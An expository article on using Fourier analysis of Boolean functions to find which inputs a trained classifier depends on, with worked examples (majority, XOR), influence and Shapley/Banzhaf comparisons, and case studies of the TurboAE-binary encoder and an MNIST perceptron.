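# Using Fourier analysis to find which inputs a trained classifier depends on

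## What the Fourier expansion of a classifier says about its inputs

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions studies functions of yes/no inputs by rewriting them as polynomials. A trained classifier with yes/no inputs is such a function. Even if it has millions of parameters, it gives one fixed answer for each combination of inputs, and a table could list all these answers. The Fourier expansion holds the same information as that table, arranged by groups of inputs instead of case by case, so one can read off which inputs affect the output, alone or in combination.

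O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, traces the word "Fourier" to a more formal development through group theory, but thinks it is often just as good to regard the analysis as writing a function as a polynomial. The inputs need not have any order in space or time, and the analysis here does not involve spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns into which engineers split a photograph. Other authors use the name "Walsh-Hadamard transform", which Bun (2022) mentions in *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis*.

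The standard source is O'Donnell's textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, published in 2014 and now free in a corrected edition (O'Donnell, 2021). O'Donnell credits Muller with first using these coefficients on Boolean functions, in 1954, and a 1988 paper by Kahn, Kalai and Linial with reviving the subject in computer science. Machine-learning researchers also rely on the book; for example, the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) refers readers to it for omitted proofs.

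### From a table of answers to a polynomial

Take a classifier with n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and write +1 for yes and −1 for no. An input might record whether an applicant has a job, whether a pixel is dark, or whether a word stays in a sentence. Write the output f(x) as +1 or −1 too. (Many textbooks use −1 for "true"; the switch flips some signs below and leaves all the sizes alone.)

For any one combination a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the product

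((1 + a₁x₁)/2) · ((1 + a₂x₂)/2) · … · ((1 + aₙxₙ)/2)

equals 1 when x is a and 0 everywhere else, because a single mismatch makes one factor zero. Multiply each such product by the classifier's answer f(a), add up all 2ⁿ of them, and the result is a polynomial that reproduces the table exactly. When one multiplies out the brackets no squares survive, since xᵢ² is always 1. What remains is the Fourier expansion:

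f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) is the product of the xᵢ with i in S.

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S of inputs, including the empty set, for which χ_S is 1. Each χ_S is a parity function, which equals +1 when an even number of the inputs in S are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The number f̂(S) in front of it is its Fourier coefficient, and the list of all the coefficients is the spectrum. As O'Donnell shows in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every function has exactly one such expansion, because the 2ⁿ parity functions form a basis for a space of 2ⁿ dimensions. The expansion is exact, but thirty inputs already give more than a billion coefficients, so the time needed to compute them matters a great deal in practice.

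There is a shorter route to a single coefficient:

f̂(S) = the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs.

Averaging f · χ_S over all inputs gives the coefficient of χ_S in the Fourier expansion of f. The product of two different parity functions is a parity function on a non-empty set, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so every term except the one for S averages to zero. If the classifier's outputs are ±1, this coefficient is the share of inputs on which f and χ_S agree, minus the share on which they disagree. A coefficient of ½ therefore means that they agree on three quarters of inputs.

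All these averages count every combination of inputs equally. Real data seldom look like that, and the choice of distribution can change the numbers.

### Majority of three

Suppose a lender's classifier approves a loan when at least two of three conditions hold. The last column of the eight-row table lists the pivotal inputs in each row, meaning any input that would change the output if it alone were flipped.

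| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | output | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + | none |
| + | + | − | + | + | − | x₁, x₂ |
| + | − | + | + | − | − | x₁, x₃ |
| − | + | + | + | − | − | x₂, x₃ |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | x₂, x₃ |
| − | + | − | − | − | + | x₁, x₃ |
| − | − | + | − | + | + | x₁, x₂ |
| − | − | − | − | + | − | none |

The output agrees with x₁ in six rows and disagrees in two, so f̂({1}) = 6/8 − 2/8 = ½, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ get ½ as well. With x₁x₂ it agrees four times and disagrees four times: coefficient 0, and the same for the other pairs. With x₁x₂x₃ it agrees only in the first and last rows, which gives 2/8 − 6/8 = −½. The empty set's coefficient is the average output, here 0. So

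f(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The rule only checks whether at least two inputs are yes, but its polynomial needs the three-way term to turn a sum into a yes or a no. Without that term, the polynomial would give 3/2 for three yeses and ½ for two; the term brings both values to 1. A non-zero coefficient on a group of inputs is therefore poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for combining them.

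The degree of a classifier is the size of the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, so majority of three has degree 3. Constant functions have degree 0, and a rule that copies one input has degree 1 (Bun, 2022, *Spectral Concentration and Learning*). The only ±1-valued functions of degree at most 1 are the constants and the rules that copy or negate a single input, so any yes/no classifier that depends on two or more inputs must have degree at least 2.

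Squaring the coefficients gives a better sense of proportion. Parseval's identity is

Σ_S f̂(S)² = the average of f(x)²,

and for a ±1-valued classifier the right-hand side is 1. (Square the expansion and average it: the cross terms vanish for the reason given above.) One can then treat f̂(S)² as the share of the classifier's total weight that lies on S. Majority of three puts ¼ on each single input and ¼ on the triple. Readers who check this against the lecture notes will find ½ for the single inputs together and ½ for the triple in O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. That is a slip, since three quarters plus one quarter is what the notes' own coefficients give.

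Degree alone doesn't show where most of a function's weight lies, because one tiny coefficient on a large set is enough to raise it. The majority function on 101 inputs has degree 101, yet about 64 per cent of its weight lies on single inputs. People often loosely call a function "low-degree" when nearly all of its weight lies on small sets, whatever its exact degree.

### Influence and total influence

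The influence of input i is the probability that flipping it changes the output, when all the inputs are random:

Infᵢ(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x with xᵢ flipped)].

In the table, x₁ is pivotal in four of the eight rows, because one vote decides a majority of three exactly when the other two disagree. Its influence is therefore ½, and x₂ and x₃ have the same influence.

The coefficients give the same number. Collect every term of the expansion that contains xᵢ and take xᵢ outside the bracket:

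f(x) = xᵢ · Dᵢ(x) + (terms without xᵢ).

Flipping xᵢ changes the output by 2Dᵢ(x) in size. Since the output can only stay put or jump between −1 and +1, Dᵢ(x) must be 0 where the flip does nothing and +1 or −1 where it matters. Its square is then 1 exactly where i is pivotal, and the average of that square is the influence. Parseval's identity, applied to Dᵢ, turns the average into a sum:

Infᵢ(f) = the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i.

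For majority of three that is ¼ from the single input plus ¼ from the triple.

Total influence adds up the influences of all the inputs. A set of size k contributes its weight to k different influences, so

I(f) = Σᵢ Infᵢ(f) = Σ_S |S| · f̂(S)².

Total influence is both the average size of a set, with each set counted by its weight, and the average number of pivotal inputs across all rows. Majority of three has total influence 3/2 because six of its eight rows have two pivotal inputs and the other two have none. Total influence is 0 for a constant, 1 for a rule that copies one input, and n for the parity of all n inputs, which is the highest possible value.

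A classifier is monotone if switching an input from no to yes never turns its answer from yes to no. O'Donnell also proves that, among monotone classifiers with an odd number n of inputs, majority has the largest total influence, roughly √(2n/π), or about 8 for 101 inputs. The same bound holds if each input pushes the answer in only one direction, even if that direction differs between inputs. A total influence of 20 on 101 inputs would therefore prove that at least one input pushes the answer towards yes in some contexts and towards no in others.

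Many models output a score rather than a yes or no. The expansion and both sums of squares carry over unchanged, but influence is no longer a probability. It is the average of Dᵢ(x)², where Dᵢ(x) is half the change in score when input i is flipped. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), which is about the type of neural network behind current language models, sets out the expansion in this real-valued form.

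### XOR, where single inputs show nothing

Now take a classifier that accepts a form when two yes/no answers on it match and rejects it when they differ. Rejection is the logical operation XOR, "one or the other and not both". The four-row table gives

f(x) = ¼[(1+x₁)(1+x₂) − (1+x₁)(1−x₂) − (1−x₁)(1+x₂) + (1−x₁)(1−x₂)].

Multiply out, and the constants cancel, the x₁ terms cancel, the x₂ terms cancel, and four copies of x₁x₂ remain:

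f(x) = x₁x₂.

The only nonzero Fourier coefficient is a 1 on the pair of inputs, so both single-input coefficients are 0. Someone who learns only that the first answer was yes still has even odds of guessing whether the classifier accepts the form, and an analyst who compares each input with the output separately will find no correlation. Yet flipping either answer always changes the output, so each input has influence 1 and the total influence is 2, the maximum for two inputs.

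An input's influence is a sum of squared coefficients, one for each set containing that input, so the input is irrelevant exactly when all of those coefficients are zero. A single non-zero coefficient on a set S therefore proves that each input in S changes the output somewhere. Proving an input irrelevant from the spectrum is much harder in practice, because all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coefficients on sets containing it must be zero. For thirty inputs, that is more than half a billion coefficients.

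### Three meanings of "depends on"

An input is relevant if changing it can ever change the classifier's output. Its influence is how often, on average, changing it does so. Its contribution to one particular prediction is usually called its attribution. In ordinary speech, "depends on" can mean any of these three, but they often differ.

If a monitor raises an alarm only when all ten of its warning lights are on, every light is relevant. But each light is pivotal only when the other nine are on, so its influence is 1/512. The Fourier coefficient is −511/512 on the empty set and 1/512 on each of the other 1,023 sets. These include the set of all ten lights, so the degree is 10, the maximum, even though a monitor that never raised an alarm would give the same answer on 1,023 of the 1,024 settings. A tester who flipped one light on a hundred random settings would most likely see no change.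 Influence depends on how often each setting occurs, but relevance does not, provided that every setting can occur.

Attribution is harder to define, and flipping one input at a time does not settle it. Suppose an applicant to the lender above meets all three conditions. She would still get the loan if any one input changed, so none of her inputs is pivotal, yet it would be strange to conclude that none of them contributed to the approval. An influence of ½ doesn't help much either, because it averages over all eight kinds of applicant. One common solution is to derive a second function from the classifier, with her application held fixed. Each ±1 input to this function records whether one of her true answers is kept (+1) or replaced by a blank or default value (−1). The function's Fourier coefficients describe her prediction alone.

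### Signed averages: Banzhaf and Shapley values

Much of the work on explaining models uses averages that keep the sign of an effect. The Banzhaf value of a feature is its average effect on the output over all subsets of the other features, each subset counting equally. With +1 for a feature that is present and −1 for one that is absent, a subset of the other features is just a setting of the other inputs. Score the output 0 or 1 for the moment. Let p₊ be the probability that adding feature i raises the output, and p₋ the probability that adding it lowers the output. Then

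influence = p₊ + p₋, and Banzhaf value = p₊ − p₋.

In terms of the original ±1-valued f, the difference p₊ − p₋ equals the single-input coefficient f̂({i}). If the output is left at ±1, each jump is twice as large and the Banzhaf value becomes 2f̂({i}). *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) has the same factor of 2 in its formula for the effect of switching an input on. Papers differ on this convention, so comparing their numbers requires checking which one each paper uses.

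On the 0/1 scale, the Banzhaf value therefore never exceeds the influence in magnitude, and the gap between their magnitudes is twice the smaller of p₊ and p₋. The magnitudes are equal exactly when one of these probabilities is zero, meaning the classifier is monotone in that input, in either direction. Majority of three is monotone in every input, and both quantities equal ½. Any classifier that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold is also monotone in each input, though calculating either quantity exactly can still take a very long time. XOR has the largest possible gap, because p₊ and p₋ are both ½, which makes the influence 1 and the Banzhaf value 0.

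The two quantities are also easy to confuse because they share a history. Penrose introduced influence as a measure of a voter's power, as O'Donnell's 2008 tutorial recounts, and the lawyer Banzhaf later rediscovered it, so writers on voting call it the Banzhaf power index. In a sensible election, an extra vote never hurts the candidate who receives it, so the signed and unsigned versions are equal and one name was enough. Trained classifiers don't necessarily have this property, so the two versions can differ.

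The widely used method SHAP applies the Shapley value to model predictions. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting with all of them absent. This gives each size of subset the same total weight, whereas the Banzhaf value gives each subset the same weight. For majority of three, with the output again scored 0 or 1, only the second feature added changes the output. Each feature comes second in a third of the orders, so each has Shapley value ⅓, compared with a Banzhaf value of ½. The Shapley values always add up to the full change between all features absent and all present, here 1, while the three Banzhaf values add up to 3/2. For XOR, both Shapley values are also zero, because the first feature added changes the output and the second changes it back, so each feature's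 effects cancel over the two orders.

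## A learned error-correcting encoder whose whole spectrum was computed

The encoder of TurboAE-binary is one of the few trained networks whose whole spectrum is known. It adds redundant bits to a message before transmission so that a decoder can correct errors caused by noise, turning 100 message bits into 300. TurboAE-binary is the binary version of TurboAE (Turbo Autoencoder), which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019. In *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues worked out which message bits each output bit of the released network depends on.

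The encoder is the cleanest test of the method, although it is a learned yes/no function that doesn't sort things into categories as an everyday classifier does. Its inputs are already bits, so nobody had to convert a grey level or an income to yes or no. Engineers test such codes on uniformly random messages, so the average that defines a Fourier coefficient is also the average they care about. Each output bit can depend on so few inputs that one can list every case.

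It also helps that the older codes are made of parity functions. A simple convolutional encoder slides along the message and computes each output bit as the XOR of a few nearby bits. If 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, XOR becomes multiplication, and each such rule is a parity function or its negation. (This reverses the coding used above, which affects only signs.) Each Fourier coefficient of the learned encoder therefore measures how closely the encoder agrees with one hand-designed rule. Turbo codes combine several convolutional encoders. According to the tutorial *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), they come close to the Shannon limit, the theoretical limit on reliable transmission. TurboAE keeps their layout but replaces the hand-designed encoders with three small neural networks, called blocks. Each block produces 100 output bits, and block 3 reads a shuffled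 copy of the message.

### From nine inputs to five

Each block is a convolutional network, which applies the same function at every position. Its first layer reads five neighbouring message bits, its second reads five neighbouring positions of the first, and its last reads a single position of the second. Output bit i can therefore depend only on message bits i−4 to i+4. The architecture sets this limit of nine inputs, so training cannot change it.

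Devroye and colleagues then estimated the influence of every message bit on every output bit and drew the results as a heatmap. Only message bits i−2 to i+2 had any influence on output bit i, so the trained network left four of its nine available inputs unused. Sampling alone can't prove that an influence is exactly zero, but running the network on all 512 settings of the nine inputs would show whether it is. A relevant input must change the output in at least one of the 256 pairs of settings that differ only in that input.

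The shades in the heatmap matter as well. In a parity function every influence is 0 or 1, so the heatmap of a simple convolutional code is purely black and white. Blocks 1 and 3 had intermediate shades, which showed that training had produced something else. Away from the edges of the message, the influences were:

| Input | Message bit | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 (shuffled message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
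| u₁ | i+2 | 15/16 | 1 | 1 |
| u₂ | i+1 | 13/16 | 0 | 1 |
| u₃ | i | 13/16 | 1 | ½ |
| u₄ | i−1 | 13/16 | 1 | 1 |
| u₅ | i−2 | 15/16 | 1 | ½ |

### The three spectra

Five inputs give a truth table of 32 rows, so the authors could compute all 32 Fourier coefficients of each block by brute force and write down an exact formula. Block 2 is u₁ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅, where ⊕ is XOR, so its only nonzero Fourier coefficient is 1.

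Block 3 is u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₃u₅, except that the network uses the negations of u₃ and u₅ in the last term. Negating an input changes only the signs of coefficients, so the plain version will do for a check by hand. Write yᵢ for the ±1 version of uᵢ. The product u₃u₅ is 1 only when both bits are 1, and its ±1 version is

½(1 + y₃ + y₅ − y₃y₅),

which equals −1 when y₃ = y₅ = −1 and +1 in the other three cases. Multiplying by y₁y₂y₄ gives the whole expansion:

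½y₁y₂y₄ + ½y₁y₂y₃y₄ + ½y₁y₂y₄y₅ − ½y₁y₂y₃y₄y₅.

There are four coefficients of size ½, and their squares add up to 1. Two of the four sets contain u₃, which gives it influence ¼ + ¼ = ½, and the same goes for u₅. All four contain u₁, u₂ and u₄, so these have influence 1. (The 2022 paper prints an extra "1 ⊕" in front of this formula. The group's later papers drop it, and the signs of the measured coefficients fit the version without it.)

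Block 1 outputs the negated XOR of all five bits, except in three of the 32 cases. The exceptions, read from bit i−2 to bit i+2, are 00100, 00101 and 10100. The block matches the negated XOR in 29 cases and differs in 3, so its largest coefficient has size 29/32 − 3/32 = 13/16. The three exceptions spread the remaining weight over the other 31 sets of bits, with seven coefficients of size 3/16 and 24 of size 1/16. The squares again add up to 1, since (169 + 63 + 24)/256 = 1. All 32 coefficients are non-zero, even though the rule can be stated in two sentences.

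None of the blocks is low-degree, even in the loose sense. Blocks 2 and 3 have no weight on single inputs, and block 1 has a coefficient of only 1/16 on each. An analyst who compared message bits with output bits one at a time would find almost no correlation, even though most of these message bits, when flipped, change the output more than 80% of the time. The XOR example in the previous section shows the same effect, but this network was not designed to illustrate it.

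### How close the encoder is to a parity

If the largest coefficient has size c, the best affine approximation, meaning a parity or its negation, is wrong on a share (1 − c)/2 of inputs. That gives 3/32, or 9.4 per cent, for block 1, nothing for block 2 and 25 per cent for block 3, where four different approximations tie. Devroye and colleagues also searched for the best approximation directly, with an optimisation program that treated each block as a black box. The approximations they found differed from the network on about 10, 2 and 25 per cent of output bits. (The published conference version gives 10, 1.5 and 24.3.)

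Block 2 has a nonzero gap even though it is exactly a parity. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating interpretations of deep-learned error-correcting codes* (Mulgund, Shekhar and colleagues, 2022), found that this is because the network pads both ends of the message and of its hidden layer with zeros. As a result, the first two and last two output bits of each block follow different rules from the rest, and the formulas above hold only for bits 3 to 98.

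The direct search also shows that knowing only some of a parity's inputs barely helps to predict it. When the search was limited to message bits i to i+4, which leaves out u₄ and u₅, the best approximations were wrong on 47 to 49 per cent of bits, only slightly better than guessing. The spectra show why. Every large coefficient in all three blocks belongs to a set that contains u₄, so the agreement disappears without that input.

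One can also test whether a function is close to a parity without knowing its truth table or which inputs are relevant. Property testing is the study of such checks, which query a function at a few random points and decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. The classical test for parities picks two random inputs x and y, multiplies them position by position to get a third input xy, and checks whether

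f(x) · f(y) = f(xy).

A parity always passes. To see what a pass says about other functions, substitute the Fourier expansion for each f and average f(x)f(y)f(xy) over all x and y. Every term that mixes different sets averages to zero, which leaves

Σ_S f̂(S)³ ≤ max f̂(S) · Σ_S f̂(S)² = max f̂(S).

The left-hand side is the share of passes minus the share of failures. So a function that fails a share α of rounds has a coefficient of at least 1 − 2α and agrees with some parity on at least a share 1 − α of all inputs. The formula gives block 2 a pass rate of 100 per cent. Blocks 1 and 3 do better on this test with their outputs negated. Block 1 would then pass about 77 per cent of rounds and block 3 would pass 62.5 per cent.

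Devroye and colleagues extend the test to a whole encoder by also picking the three output positions at random. They prove that 2/ε rounds are enough to reject, with probability at least two thirds, any encoder that differs from the nearest suitable parity rule on at least a fraction ε of its output. For ε = 0.1, this takes 20 rounds and 60 queries, regardless of message length. Their theorem assumes that the sliding window wraps around from the end of the message to the beginning, which TurboAE's does not. The test doesn't identify the parity, and the authors regard it as a preliminary check. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023), by Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues, reports identifying the dominant sets by queries alone, without using the known window.

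### Recovering the function from its influences

Devroye and colleagues prove that the influences of each block determine its function, up to negating some inputs or the output, even though five influences contain much less information than a truth table with 32 rows. The influences cannot show which inputs are negated, or whether the output is, because negation leaves every influence unchanged.

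If an input has influence 1, flipping it always flips the output, so the function is that input XORed with a function of the others. Block 2 has four such inputs and one irrelevant input, so it must compute the XOR of those four or its negation. In block 3, removing the three inputs with influence 1 leaves a function of u₃ and u₅ in which both have influence ½. Of the sixteen functions of two bits, this rules out the constants, the single inputs, XOR, and their negations. The remaining eight are u₃u₅ and its variants with inputs or output negated.

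For block 1, let g be 1 where the block's output differs from the XOR of all five inputs and 0 elsewhere. Flipping an input changes g exactly when it doesn't change the block's output, so the influences for g are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. Each input divides the 32 rows into 16 pairs, so g changes across 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 pairs in total. Swapping 0 and 1 if necessary, we can assume g is 1 on at most 16 rows. Each row belongs to five pairs, so one or two rows give at most 10 changes. Four or more give at least 12, by a known inequality about the boundaries of such sets, so there must be three. Three rows give 15 changes, minus 2 for each pair with both rows among the three, so there must be two such pairs. One row therefore differs from each of the other two in a single input. These inputs are u₁ and u₅, the two with influence 1/16. Only the location of the three rows is still undetermined,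 and negating inputs changes it.

The authors call this a very special case and don't expect it in general. Majority of three, for example, has influences ½, ½ and ½, but so does the rule "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃", where x₁ matters when the other two differ and each of the others matters half the time. Negations can't turn one rule into the other, since majority has Fourier weight on the set of all three inputs and the if-then-else rule has none there. The encoder was recoverable because its influences are so extreme. Most of them equal 1 in blocks 2 and 3, and none is below 13/16 in block 1.

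### Replacing the network with its formulas

An exact formula computes the same bits as the network, so replacing the encoder with it should not change the output, but it does allow a different decoder. Devroye and colleagues paired their formulas with BCJR, a standard algorithm that calculates how probable each message bit is, given the received signal. With Gaussian noise, the usual benchmark, this combination made fewer bit errors than the complete TurboAE-binary at every noise level they tried. The affine approximations did as well as the exact formulas, and sometimes better, although one of them disagrees with its block on a quarter of all bits. Devroye and colleagues suggest that the non-linear terms may be a "bug" that remained because training stopped before reaching a pure parity.

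The follow-up by Mulgund and colleagues qualifies the result about decoders. When they gave the learned decoder extra training for each encoder it was paired with, it beat BCJR on the same encoder at all but the noisiest settings. The special rules for the edge bits made no noticeable difference, but the choice among the four tied approximations to block 3 did. The negated XOR of u₁, u₂, u₄ and u₅ gave fewer errors than the network's own encoder and u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ gave more, although both agree with block 3 on exactly 75 per cent of inputs. The size of a parity's coefficient shows how closely the parity or its negation matches the network, but it is a poor guide to how well either would work as a replacement.

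### Coefficients during training

Devroye and colleagues (2023) trained TurboAE-binary from scratch several times. In the four runs they show for block 1, at most five of the 32 coefficients held 95 per cent of the weight. Block 1 of the originally released network needs 20 coefficients to reach that share. At the start of training, the largest coefficients almost always belonged to single inputs, but later they belonged to larger sets of inputs. An analyst who inspected the encoder early would therefore see separate single-input effects, most of which disappear by the end of training.

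In the same study, the authors also asked whether training naturally stops at parities. They fixed a BCJR decoder, described a small turbo code directly by its Fourier coefficients and measured the loss along straight lines between codes. Codes made of three different parities were always local minima on these lines, but a code made of three copies of x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ was not. This fits the idea that training pulls encoders towards parities. However, a minimum along a line need not be a minimum in every direction, and the real network may not be able to represent all of these codes.

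Mulgund, Devroye and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Training of Deep Learned Turbo codes*, separated the loss into a part that depends only on the encoder and a part that measures how far the decoder falls short of the best possible one. In a real-valued version of TurboAE with 40-bit messages, the loss sometimes stayed flat for hundreds of rounds of training and then dropped quickly. The drops began with a sudden improvement in the encoder, and the decoder caught up soon afterwards. They suggest checking how the Fourier coefficients change during these drops, but did not try this. The group has since studied other learned codes with other tools. *Interpreting Deepcode, a learned feedback code* (2024) fits short non-linear expressions to an encoder that also receives feedback about the noise. Shekhar, Devroye and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting KO Codes*, remove parts of the network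 to find which ones it needs.

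## A digit-recognition network analysed from random samples

Each block of TurboAE-binary depends on only five bits, so Devroye and colleagues could compute its whole spectrum. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a classifier for such images has 2⁷⁸⁴ coefficients, a 237-digit number and far too many to compute. Kevin Swingler, a computer scientist at the University of Stirling, instead estimated a few of them from random inputs. His 2014 conference paper, *A Walsh Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron Function*, applied the method to digits of only 25 pixels, and the extended version, *Opening the Black Box* (2016), used full-sized digits. His networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the layer below and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it.

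### Three toy functions during training

Swingler first trained networks on three simple functions whose structure is known exactly and computed the networks' Fourier coefficients after every pass through the training data.

OneMax counts the inputs that are yes, so only single inputs and the constant have non-zero coefficients. During training, the network gained many extra coefficients and lost them almost 1,000 passes after its error reached its minimum. They were presumably small, because large ones would have raised the error.

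The symmetry function arranges the inputs in a square and counts the left-right mirrored pairs that match. Each pair is a copy of the matching rule from the XOR example, so all the weight apart from the constant lies on pairs. The single-input coefficients still grew first, and the error fell quickly only when the pair coefficients overtook them. In another network with the same structure they never did, and training stalled on a poor approximation dominated by single inputs. (Whether networks generally favour small sets is a matter for a later section.)

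The k-bit trap divides the inputs into blocks of k. A block with at least one no scores the number of noes minus 1, but a block with only yeses scores k, the maximum. For a block of four this is

(number of noes) − 1 + 5 · [all four are yes],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The bracket expands into all 16 parity functions with coefficient 1/16 each, so every set of two or more inputs in the block gets 5/16, and every single input gets 5/16 − ½ = −3/16. The single-input terms therefore point away from the best answer, which is the trap. In Swingler's network these terms grew first, shrank as they drove the error up, and then recovered. He reports that they made the strongest contribution in the end. That is true of the average over all sets of a given size, the measure he defines, once there are two or more blocks, because most pairs then straddle two blocks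 and have coefficient 0. Within a block, the larger sets have the larger coefficients.

### What one random sample gives

A Fourier coefficient is the average of f(x) · χ_S(x) over all inputs, so one can estimate it by running the network on m random inputs and averaging the products. If the outputs lie between −1 and +1, each product has variance at most 1, and the standard error of the average is at most 1/√m. Swingler used 50,000 inputs, so the standard error is at most 0.0045.

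The size of S does not enter into this. The same 50,000 outputs serve for every set, and only the parity function that multiplies them changes. Swingler writes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of the set, but for any one coefficient, at a fixed absolute accuracy, it doesn't grow at all. What grows is the number of coefficients one might want at once, and the price of that is mild. The chance that one estimate is off by more than b is at most 2e^(−mb²/2), so the chance that any of M estimates is off by that much is at most M times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

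b = √(2 ln(2M/δ) / m).

With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the estimates of the constant and the 784 single-pixel coefficients are all accurate to within 0.020. If the coefficients for the 306,936 pairs of pixels are included, all the estimates together are accurate to within 0.026.

Real coefficients are hard to tell from noise. If every pair coefficient were exactly zero, about 14,000 of the estimates would still lie more than two standard errors from zero. An analyst can avoid these false positives by keeping only estimates larger than 0.026, but then loses every real coefficient whose estimate falls below that threshold. Parseval's identity allows at most about 1,500 coefficients of that size, but it also allows the weight to be spread over far more sets with much smaller coefficients.

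*Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) shows that a function's Fourier weight can't be spread over many tiny coefficients if the function has degree at most d and values between −1 and 1. For such functions, an inequality that goes back to Bohnenblust and Hille bounds the sum of |f̂(S)|^(2d/(d+1)) by a constant that depends on d but not on the number of inputs, n. One can therefore discard every estimate below b(1 + √(d+1)) and add up the remaining terms to get a good approximation of the function. For a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of n. The older Low-Degree Algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan, which Bun also describes, keeps the estimate for every set S of at most d inputs, and its guarantee for such functions needs roughly nᵈ log n samples.

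The improvement is limited for someone with a trained network, because the constant grows quickly with d and the network may not have low degree. The theorem also reduces the number of network runs but not the arithmetic. The analyst still has to compute an average for every set of up to d pixels, and an image of 784 pixels has 80 million sets of three.

### The MNIST network

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as 28 × 28 pixel images with grey levels from 0 to 255. Swingler used a threshold to make each pixel black or white, and trained a network with 784 inputs, 20 hidden units and ten outputs, one per digit. It classified 89 per cent of the digits correctly, which he calls poor compared with serious attempts. He then fed it 50,000 random patterns, in which each pixel was black or white with equal probability, and estimated the 784 single-pixel coefficients of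 each output.

Swingler drew each set of coefficients as an image, with black for positive, white for negative and grey for values near zero. For the digit 1, four or five central pixels were strongly positive, a few at the top left and bottom right were negative, and the rest were near zero. He concluded that the network relied too heavily on a few pixels and would perform poorly if noise altered them. When he trained a network with 10 per cent of the pixels flipped at random each time an image was presented, accuracy rose to 93 per cent and the coefficients for some digits, though not all, formed a recognisable shape.

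Swingler's earlier study of 25-pixel digits shows the same thing more clearly. Only the 1 had a black pixel in the second row of the centre column, and that pixel had a large coefficient in the network trained on clean images. When the training images had 30 per cent noise, many more pixels contributed. The plots of the coefficients are suggestive, but each has its own scale from white to black, so they can't be compared in absolute terms. Even coefficients that were all close to zero would produce some black and white pixels.

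Swingler also measured how well the single-pixel terms reproduce each MNIST network's output on random patterns. The root mean squared error was 0.17 for the first network, 0.32 for the one trained with noise, and 0.10 for a third, trained on images shifted by up to four pixels. He inferred that single pixels account for most of what the first network does, and that the noise-trained one relies more on combinations of pixels. The third result surprised him because he expected shifting to make individual pixels less informative. It had done so in a toy test with 5 × 5 images, where the 1 was a vertical bar in a random place. Single-pixel coefficients there were nearly uniform, and the largest pair coefficients were positive for pixels in the same column and negative for pixels in different columns.

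These three errors don't justify that much interpretation. The squared error is the weight on larger sets plus sampling noise. It has to be compared with the variance of the output, which Swingler doesn't give. An output that is 1 on one random pattern in a hundred and 0 on the others has a standard deviation of 0.10, so a constant prediction would match the third network's error. Sampling errors of 0.0045 in each of 785 coefficients would also add up to a root mean squared error of about 0.125, although the noise would be smaller for an output that is usually near 0.

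Random patterns also look nothing like digits. About half the pixels are black, scattered like static on an old television. By the kind of bound used above, the chance that even one of the 50,000 patterns came within 250 pixels of any of MNIST's 60,000 training images is less than one in a trillion. Swingler counts this as a strength, since random patterns need no labels and test the network far outside its training data. But his coefficients then describe how a pixel moves the output in the middle of static, and a pixel may act quite differently in the middle of a 7. (Later sections return to other input distributions.)

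Swingler only suggests where to look for combinations of pixels in MNIST. One could start with the pixels that have large single coefficients, or with those that have none, as the symmetry function would require. One could instead try only pairs of neighbouring pixels, assuming that pen strokes are continuous, which reduces the number of pairs from 306,936 to 2,970.

### Influences need pairs of inputs

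Although a random sample can be used to estimate every coefficient, it is little help in estimating a pixel's influence, which is the sum of 2⁷⁸³ squared coefficients. The exception is when a yes/no classifier is monotone in an input, because the absolute value of the coefficient for that input alone then equals its influence. Otherwise, it is easier to use the definition of influence directly, by taking a random input, flipping xᵢ, and checking whether the answer changes. This requires query access, meaning the freedom to choose inputs, because two independent random images will practically never differ in exactly one pixel.

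Score each pair 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is Infᵢ(f), and Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent scores misses it by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). For n inputs, the chance that at least one estimate misses is at most n times that. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

For n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6 and the denominator is 0.0002, so the analyst needs about 53,000 pairs per input. Multiplying by n is valid even if the estimates depend on one another, so all inputs can share the same 53,000 starting points. This reduces the total from 106 million runs of the classifier to about 53 million. Halving ε quadruples the number of pairs, but increasing the number of inputs from a thousand to a million only raises the number of pairs per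 input to about 88,000. At ε = 0.01, an influence of 1/512, like that of each light in the ten-light alarm, would still be indistinguishable from zero.

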